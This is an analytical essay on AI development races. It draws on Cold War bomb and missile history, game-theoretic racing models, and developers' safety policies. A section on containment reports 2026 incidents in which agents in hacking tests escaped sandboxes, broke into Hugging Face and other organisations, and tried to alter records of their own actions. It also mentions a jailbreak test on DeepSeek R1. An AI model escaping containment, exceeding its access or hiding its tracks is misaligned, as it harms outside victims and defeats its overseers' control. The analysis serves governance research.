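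The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the first American one. The Manhattan Project had taken about three and a half years, and the historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country has built a bomb faster since. The Soviet crash programme took only about half a year longer than the Manhattan Project, although the war had devastated the Soviet Union. Most of the gap between the tests came from the late Soviet start. A follower that commits only after seeing the leader succeed will trail by roughly the time the whole project takes.

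Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts it at "probably a year to two years". By that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without espionage, and the gap would have been 61 to 73 months. This range fits with a Soviet test in September 1951 of an improved bomb that weighed half as much as the one dropped on Nagasaki and was about twice as powerful. The test suggests that Soviet physicists could design a good weapon themselves by then. But they had learned from their first test, and they might have finished their own design sooner if they had not been copying the American one.

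Gordin's account suggests the saving was smaller. He argues that problems with uranium supply and heavy industry slowed the Soviet programme far more than physics did. The Americans had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, so the Soviet Union had to search Central Asia for its own. A stolen design cannot bring the first test forward if the builders are still waiting for plutonium. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, adds that both the plutonium reactor and the uranium enrichment plant had trouble starting up.

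But espionage may also have helped with the industrial work. Kurchatov followed the Manhattan Project in working on both plutonium and uranium-235. Knowing which methods had worked for the Americans probably saved him from building some expensive plants that would have failed.

The time that the public proof of Hiroshima saved the Soviet programme is even harder to estimate. Hiroshima confirmed physicists' suspicion that a bomb was possible and persuaded Stalin to fund one, which the spies had failed to do. The time saved depends on how long he would otherwise have waited, which nobody can know. The evidence is also still changing. Russia declassified a great deal of material after Holloway finished his book, and in 2019 two historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, Oscar Seborer. An associate of his told an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for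 the 'A' bomb", but the historians were still waiting for files that would show what his work involved, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

American officials expected a longer gap. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, gave three different forecasts in the last months of 1945, the longest being 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who relied more on what they knew of Soviet scientists, predicted in 1946 that a Soviet bomb would take five years. In September 1948, less than a year before the test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible.

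Groves was right about the obstacles, but he did not allow for a dictator who could force an impoverished country to overcome them. Gordin also finds that forecasters rarely said what they meant by having a bomb. Some may have meant a first test, and others a stockpile or a way to deliver a bomb. "Five years" remained a popular answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept getting later.

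### Missiles, satellites and a false alarm

The space races were much closer because both countries had been working on rockets since the 1940s, partly with captured German engineers and equipment. Neither had to wait for the other to show that a satellite was possible. In September 1956 a US Army team flew a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its final stage had been live, but the team had orders not to try. The four-month gap between the first Soviet and American satellites, in 1957 and 1958, was therefore partly due to an American decision about which team should go first. President Eisenhower did not think he was in a space race, and Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* explains that Sputnik did not take the US government by surprise.

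The public reacted very differently, and in the following years many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs. In November 1957 US intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The US planned to have 65 Atlas ICBMs by 1961.

In a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA historical collection, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. Air Force intelligence had calculated that the Soviet Union would want about 500 bombers to attack the US, and assumed it was building them in batches of ten. CIA analysts studied the aircraft's tail numbers and found batches of only five. Kaplan says the Air Force then in effect replaced the bombers with missiles in its estimates and kept the total.

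In the same collection, the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter compare the projections in an estimate completed in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Projection of most US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
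| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main projection for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The Soviet Union flew its first ICBM 15 months before the US did, but nearly four years later it had only four launchers. The missile was clumsy, used a fuel mixture that could not be stored in it for long and needed enormous support facilities, so Soviet planners decided to wait for better models. The US put its first unit into service in 1959 and kept adding more. Bird and Bird conclude that any missile gap favoured the US by 1961, and probably from 1959.

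There were signs that the forecast was wrong. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. An executive at the company that made Atlas argued that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so either the test count or the forecast had to be wrong. He suspected the count, but it was correct. Analysts could not find any launch sites outside the test ranges, but most of the country had not been photographed, so they could not rule them out. Meanwhile, Nikita Khrushchev was boasting that mass production had begun.

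Institutional interests also distorted the estimates. The Air Force could use a large Soviet missile force to argue for a large American one, which it would operate, and its estimates were usually the highest. The Army and Navy gave much lower estimates, which were closer to the truth, but others dismissed them because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. RAND researchers got their estimates from the Air Force. To check whether their conclusions would hold for a smaller Soviet attack, they assumed 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered cautious.

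Two new sources settled the question. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

By then the mistake had influenced American policy. The apparent Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once and to provide new support for science education. Eisenhower resisted some of the pressure, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing bombers. But he also allowed more U-2 flights to search for missiles, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot one down and captured its pilot. The programmes continued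 after the scare ended, and the US later deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

The intelligence estimates were probably only part of the cause. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that they contributed to the crisis but did not create it, and blames the impression made by the sudden run of Soviet missile tests and space flights. The agency was defending its own work, but the timing partly supports its argument, since the first estimate of 500 missiles came after Sputnik.

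### How far the record applies to AI

About three in eight of the races in the table ended in a near-tie, but this share is not a reliable base rate because the races are not independent. Half of them depended partly on the progress of one Soviet rocket, which flew as an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik two months later. Later versions of it carried the first cosmonaut and the first successful Soviet reconnaissance satellite.

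The table also leaves out races that only one side finished. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, so that race has no second date. *Are you really in a race?* recounts how fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the Manhattan Project's scientists, but Germany never built one. Including such cases would make near-ties look rarer.

The number of competitors creates a different bias. The Cold War table covers two competitors, while *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two simultaneous AI races, one among about five companies and one between two superpowers. Extra competitors tend to bring the first two arrivals closer together, so the Cold War is a better guide to the gap between the US and China than to the gap between American companies.

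The point about when rivals started probably does carry over to AI. AI developers are all working on automated research already, so their position is more like that of the rocket builders in 1957 than that of the Soviet bomb programme in 1945. A secret breakthrough could change this. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas behind modern encryption by the early 1970s, but academics published them only in 1976 and 1978. The ideas required no factories, and the academics took years to catch up because they didn't know about the British work.

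Theft could save an AI developer much more time than it saved Kurchatov. He received designs but still had to find uranium, build reactors and train a workforce. A developer that steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run it as soon as it has enough chips. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. The American attempt to control uranium slowed the Soviet programme, but the Soviet Union found other deposits because uranium was much more common than people had thought. Advanced chips are harder to replace because they have to be manufactured.

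The largest difference between these races and AI is how quickly a leader can use its lead. The US nuclear monopoly lasted long enough for some Americans to propose preventive war and for Washington to offer international control under the Baruch Plan, but the arsenal was small for much of that time, with only about a dozen bombs two years after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union lost its lead in missiles before it had built a useful force. An AI developer that automates its research could start using its lead at once, on chips it already owns. A gap of four months, which made little military difference in 1958, could therefore matter a great deal. Physical production would still slow some uses of the lead, because a better weapon design still has to be manufactured.

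Governments may also misjudge an AI race as badly as they misjudged these two. The US overestimated its lead in atomic bombs and later did not realise it was ahead in missiles. Gordin sees a similar problem in forecasts of advanced AI, where companies now keep the secrets, as military agencies did in the 1940s, and forecasters are again vague about what they are predicting. Satellites ended the missile scare because launch sites are large and fixed. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images will not show how much of the research inside still needs people.

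## Does a close race make developers take more risk?

A developer with a close rival may be tempted to cut safety precautions, because testing and oversight take time and a delay of a few weeks could put its rival ahead. Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of this temptation. In most of them a close race can be dangerous, but they differ on who takes the risks and whether it helps for rivals to know how close they are.

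### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

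Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, and that depends on how far the runner-up would go to beat it:

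1. If the leader wins with safety s, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value the runner-up places on a rival's success.
2. If the runner-up wins with its own safety level, s₂, it can expect s₂. Cutting corners to win is therefore worthwhile as long as s₂ stays above s(1 − e).
3. The runner-up also has to make up for its lower capability, so it wins only if s₂ is below s − Δ.
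4. Both conditions can hold only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore keep the runner-up from overtaking it only by holding its own safety at or below Δ/e, the formula in the paper. If Δ is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still expect to win is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader chose 0.3, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2. That would give the runner-up an expected payoff of just under 0.2, compared with 0.15 from losing. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. Two exactly equal teams would take no precautions.

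Δ is an amount of capability, so it doesn't translate directly into weeks or months. For developers at the automation threshold, the practical comparison is probably between the leader's lead in time and the delay that precautions would cause. If both developers are on the same path, a leader that is two months ahead can spend two months on safety work before its rival draws level, however fast research is moving. If it were only two weeks ahead, its rival would overtake it during that work.

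### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk when capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than cutting corners. The table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
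|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

The paper's most surprising finding is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. When μ is 4, the risk is much higher if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and weak teams seldom win. If teams can also see their rivals' capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong they both are. But when μ is 1, the risk is higher if teams know only their own capability, so the paper doesn't support a general rule that developers should hide their progress.

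Extra teams usually increase the danger. When everyone's capability is public, they do so because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between the top two is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception in the table is when μ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, because more teams then make a weak winner less likely.

### Models with luck and waiting

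In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If one state's capability minus safety exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 raises the chance of winning only from 50 to about 52 percent, so cutting safety achieves little. When m is 50, the same lead raises it to about 99 percent.

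The effect of public information on safety depends on how much luck affects who wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage almost guarantees a win, so public information is usually safer than private information. A near-tie in AI could be either kind of race. The order of arrival might depend on whose training run finishes first, which is mostly luck, but a developer that expects a few weeks' lead to become permanent may still sacrifice a lot of safety for a small advantage.

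The original model also gives each team only one decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can wait while they learn to use a dangerous technology more safely. Either state can deploy early, and a more capable version is more likely both to win and to cause a shared disaster. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far less capable, doesn't use a risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not too far behind does use one, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up.

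A perfect tie is the worst case in *Racing to the Precipice*, but among rival states, one that is a few months behind could be more dangerous than an equal if there is enough hostility and the chance to wait.

In two recent models, rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but tied companies can stably wait for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either behaviour can be stable.

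Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 4 percent a year if they race and 2 percent if they hold back, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Both would do better by holding back if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 2 percent a year, because that risk would outweigh the two extra percentage points of growth. Whether they actually hold back also depends on how much one of them could gain by breaking away.

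Tied companies can stay cautious here because each can see the other speed up and respond. If companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. This result is the opposite of the best-known one in *Racing to the Precipice*, and it probably fits automated research better, since developers make decisions over months and can change course. But it assumes that companies know how large the risk is, and real developers don't.

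### When regulation helps

If competition pushes developers to take risks, a regulator could require them all to be careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this would be an improvement. In its model, a developer that ignores safety works faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and developers copy whichever strategy seems most successful.

Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and that the race will be short. If an unsafe developer's chance of a setback is below about 33 percent, developers do better on average when they all ignore safety, because the extra speed more than makes up for the losses, and regulation would make them worse off. If the chance is above about 78 percent, most of them choose safety anyway. Competition pushes them into risks that they would all be better off avoiding only if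 the chance is between those figures.

These limits apply only if we count just the benefits to the developers. The results hold when the developers share the damage from a setback, but a disaster caused by advanced AI could also harm people outside the race, which would justify regulation at much lower levels of risk. In a later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge and punishing those who break it. They find that this benefits society in every short race they consider.

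### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. This chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

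Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The strongest other pattern in the decisions of the 338 participants was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, which fits the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But in the fullest analysis, this second pattern was only just statistically significant when the researchers accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113).

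The study is therefore better evidence that risk-taking spreads between rivals than that a narrow gap causes it. The players also put only themselves at risk, and a company's board might behave differently.

### What companies have promised

Two leading developers have written their rivals' behaviour into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also promises to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as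 its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The clause matters most in a close race, because a rival far behind would have no comparable system to release. The clause's conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Developers may also be under pressure to test faster. OpenAI said in the same update that it was improving its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up with the "faster cadence", alongside slower expert evaluations. This is only weak evidence that competition is making companies less careful, because automated tests can be good and OpenAI attributed the faster pace to technical progress.

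Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not be sure they would be safe. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards. Many outsiders nevertheless thought the company had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

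Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes the company's caution depend on its position in the race. The relevant commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which include AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up suggests that Anthropic may be close to meeting this second test.

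Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

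Neither promise applies in a near-tie with even one careless competitor. Anthropic says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The first promise closely resembles the rule s = Δ/e, since the leader takes the precautions that its lead allows.

Company leaders have described the problem in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve.

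These policies and remarks show that developers consider close competition a reason not to slow down alone, but not how much extra risk anyone has taken because of it. A company that wanted to move fast for other reasons could also use its rivals as an excuse.

### Anthropic's argument about China

In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic argues that a "neck-and-neck" race between the US and China would put more pressure on companies in both countries to release models quickly without careful testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants the US to secure a large lead, which it thinks would also help in talks with China about safety.

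It supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

The test results are a good reason to worry about what Chinese developers release, but they don't show that a close race made those developers careless. They might be just as careless if they were two years behind. To support the argument about closeness, Anthropic would need evidence that developers become less careful as a gap narrows.

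A lead over China would still leave the American companies in a close race with one another. Under its own policy, Anthropic can drop its promise to use a lead for safety because of a competitor anywhere, including in the United States. A lead over China might make the US government more willing to regulate its own companies, but the lead alone would not remove the pressure they put on one another.

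Trying to build the lead could create the race that Anthropic wants to avoid. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to get there first could provoke it into racing. They warn that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. If they are right about China's intentions, starting such a race would increase the competitive pressure on the US.

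### Would a comfortable leader be more careful?

A developer with no close rivals could still be reckless. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that profit from more advanced technology but risk a disaster that ends those profits. A monopolist keeps going as long as the percentage gain in future profits is larger than the chance of disaster. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 2 percent and carried a 1 percent chance of ruin, the monopolist would continue, because it counts only its own losses. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies that can see each other stop may not go much further than the monopolist would. Competition does more damage when each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped, since both may then race until disaster strikes.

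Close rivals might also check each other. A competitor has the expertise to recognise a dangerous shortcut and a commercial reason to publicise it. But in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a rival's model can test OpenBrain's misaligned one only because the president orders it. Real rivals have much less access to each other's internal systems, so they would probably catch careless public releases more often than careless research.

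Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and costs no more to implement. It does not promise to delay a model to do so, which limits the effect to precautions that are fairly easy to adopt.

Customers can punish a careless developer by switching to a competitor, if there is one. In the same scenario, the hospital deaths lead NeuroMorph to withdraw its model and spend more on safety. A monopolist might lose fewer customers after a similar failure. But this pressure works best when people use the product and can see the harm. Near the automation threshold, much of the danger may come from systems that customers can't boycott because the developer uses them only for its own research.

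Finally, a large lead gives a developer time to take precautions but no reason to take them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because the lead has no other use. A real company could use the same months to increase its revenue or extend its lead. Anthropic has promised to choose safety, but it can revise its own policy, as it did in February. It also may never have clear evidence that its rivals are far behind while they keep their best models private. A government that wanted a leading company to use its advantage for safety would probably have to require this by law.

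## Does safety depend on the most careless developer or the best one?

When several developers cross the automation threshold at about the same time, each relies on the others' precautions. Depending on how their efforts combine, three careful companies may be unable to make up for a careless fourth, or one company's discovery may protect them all.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways in which contributions to a public good can combine. A public good is one that benefits everybody, including people who did nothing to provide it. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people and X is the amount that everyone receives, the rules are:

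- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution counts equally, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides.

### Dykes and vaccines

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good is flood protection on Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so making any other dyke higher adds no protection.

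A vaccine is a best-shot good. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of the two polio vaccines in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A private American organisation funded the research on both, and countries around the world now use them.

Each rule gives people different reasons to contribute. A resident of Anarchia can't free-ride, because if he builds nothing he floods himself too, but he may not build if he doubts that the others will. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a simple game in which two players can each contribute 1, and each receives 2 if both do. Both then gain 1, but a player who contributes alone loses 1. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if the other player is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. In a version with four players who decide independently, each would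 need to be about 79 percent confident in each of the other three.

Contributors to a weakest-link good do better when they can see what others have done. According to Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, when they contribute in turn, they settle on the highest level that the least willing of them would choose. Developers might reach a similar result by disclosing their security measures to one another.

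Under the best-shot rule, everyone would rather let somebody else provide the good. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to provide too little of a public good under all three rules, but that the shortfall is usually smallest for weakest-link goods and largest for best-shot ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments.

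But free-riding need not prevent a discovery if one party has enough to gain. Barrett notes that a polio vaccine was worth more to the United States alone than it cost to develop. No rich country had as strong a reason to develop vaccines for tropical diseases.

Many real goods fall between these rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to Hirshleifer's original paper, describes a range of cases in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help. The economist Todd Sandler and others later called these "weaker-link" goods. AI safety includes several goods, and they don't all follow the same rule.

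### Containing a dangerous system

Containment looks like a weakest-link good because an AI system that escapes from one developer can attack computers anywhere. In July 2026 a containment failure at OpenAI harmed another company. OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents, supposedly isolated from one another, working on tests of hacking ability. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

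Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Such changes could have spread the damage to many more organisations. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, so it could not have prevented the escape by being more careful.

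Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own test records two days later. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. One model had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 systems, and another had scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

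More developers make a weakest-link good harder to provide. Varian shows that if being careful is a bigger burden for some people than for others, a larger group will tend to include someone with a heavier burden, and that person sets the level of safety for everyone. He also finds that making people pay for any damage they cause is not generally enough to fix this. A developer that expected full compensation for a disaster would have less reason to take care. A rule that makes developers liable only if they fall below a set standard of care works better, because each can avoid liability by meeting it.

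Another remedy is to help whoever is weakest. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since the disease could return from any country that still had it, and some poor countries could not eliminate it without help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the additional cost of eradication at about $100 million in total and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, yet describes how governments struggled to raise the money. Near-tied AI developers would probably find it even harder to fund such help, because the company that most needed help with security could be a close competitor.

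Containment would stop being a weakest-link good if potential victims could protect themselves. Brooks points out that even on Anarchia, a careful resident could build an extra dyke inland, along the border with his neighbour. If two people shared a square island equally, he would have to build along all four sides of his land instead of three, making his dyke 50% longer, but he would no longer depend on his neighbour. Banks, hospitals and rival developers could likewise try to make their own systems secure enough to withstand an escaped AI. Hugging Face's defences detected the intrusion, but only after the agents had got in.

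### Discovering an alignment method

A method that makes AI systems reliably pursue their developers' intended goals looks like a best-shot good, because only one developer has to find it. Developers also have private reasons to look for such a method, since an unreliable system is hard to sell and dangerous to use for research. One of them might pay for the whole discovery, as the United States could have paid for the whole discovery of the polio vaccine.

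The discovery helps everyone only if the company that makes it shares the method and the method works on models unlike that company's own. A developer will concentrate on its own models, so companies with different designs or less computing power might get little from its research, much as poor countries got little from research on the diseases of rich ones.

A developer with a close rival might also decline to use an alignment method that delayed its next model. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, for example, covers only those that cost no more to implement than its own. An alignment method could therefore be a best-shot good to discover but a weakest-link good to adopt.

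### Monitoring and defence

Defending computer systems is closer to summation. Software contains many flaws, and each one that is fixed leaves attackers with one fewer way in, largely regardless of which developer finds it.

In its response in July, Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. The guardrails made the commercial models safer in one respect but also less useful to a defender.

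Additive goods suffer from free-riding. In Varian's model, the person who gains most from the good relative to the cost of providing it does all the work. A near-tied developer might similarly leave shared defences to whichever rival has the most to lose.

Some monitoring and defence isn't additive. Anthropic can't make up for poor monitoring inside OpenAI by watching its own agents more closely, so internal monitoring is closer to a weakest-link good unless companies give outsiders access. Barrett also treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens every other. He expects countries to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

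### The arithmetic for four developers

Suppose that four developers each have a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control and a 30 percent chance of finding a working alignment method. These figures are only illustrations. If the developers' results are independent, the chances that at least one loses control and that at least one finds a method are:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent

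For a single developer the figures would be 10 and 30 percent, so adding developers increases both the danger and the chance of a solution.

The developers' results will probably not be independent, because the developers use similar methods and may share the same flaws. The table compares independence with two alternatives. In the middle row, there is a 50 percent chance that all four developers get the same result and a 50 percent chance that their results are independent. In the last row, all four always get the same result.

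| Relation between the developers' results | At least one loses control | All four lose control | At least one finds a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 0.01% | 76% |
| Half shared | 22% | 5% | 53% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Shared flaws make it less likely that at least one developer loses control of its AI, but much more likely that all of them do. Shared research ideas also make a discovery less likely, because four developers that try the same thing are in effect making one attempt.

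The incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest that failures at different developers are partly related. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic blamed its incident on a failure of containment. The immediate causes differed, but both companies were running similar hacking tests in environments that turned out not to be secure.

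The developers' risks are unlikely to be equal either. If one careless developer has a 30 percent chance of losing control and three careful ones have 5 percent each, the chance of at least one loss is 40 percent. Removing all the risk from the three careful developers would reduce this to 30 percent, while halving the careless developer's risk would reduce it to 27 percent. With these numbers, the careless developer matters more than the other three combined.

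Sharing a good method can reduce the danger considerably. In the example of four equal developers, suppose that a working method cuts a developer's chance of losing control from 10 percent to 2 percent. If each developer can use only a method it found itself, the overall chance of at least one loss falls from 34 to 27 percent. If whoever finds a method shares it and all four use it, the chance falls to 14 percent.

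Relying on a single method is also dangerous, because a hidden flaw in it could make all four developers lose control. If all four adopt the method and it has no such flaw, the chance of at least one loss of control is about 8 percent. A 5 percent chance of that flaw raises the total to about 12 percent. A holdout with a sound alternative would then be valuable, but one that simply refused to take precautions would not. If three developers adopt the method and the fourth stays at a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one loss is 15 percent even if the method has no hidden flaw.

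None of these figures depends directly on the gap between developers. Four developers with independent 10 percent risks have a 34 percent chance of at least one loss whether they cross the threshold in the same week or over ten years. A longer gap helps if the later developers use the time to learn from the earlier ones, or if the leader can stop a careless follower. Anthropic's quick review shows that a warning can reach a close rival within days, but Anthropic's own models had already broken into other organisations by then.

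### Could well-behaved systems restrain a bad one?

A single loss of control might be survivable if the other developers' AI systems could keep the uncontrolled one in check. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a premise that would support this hope. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

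The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

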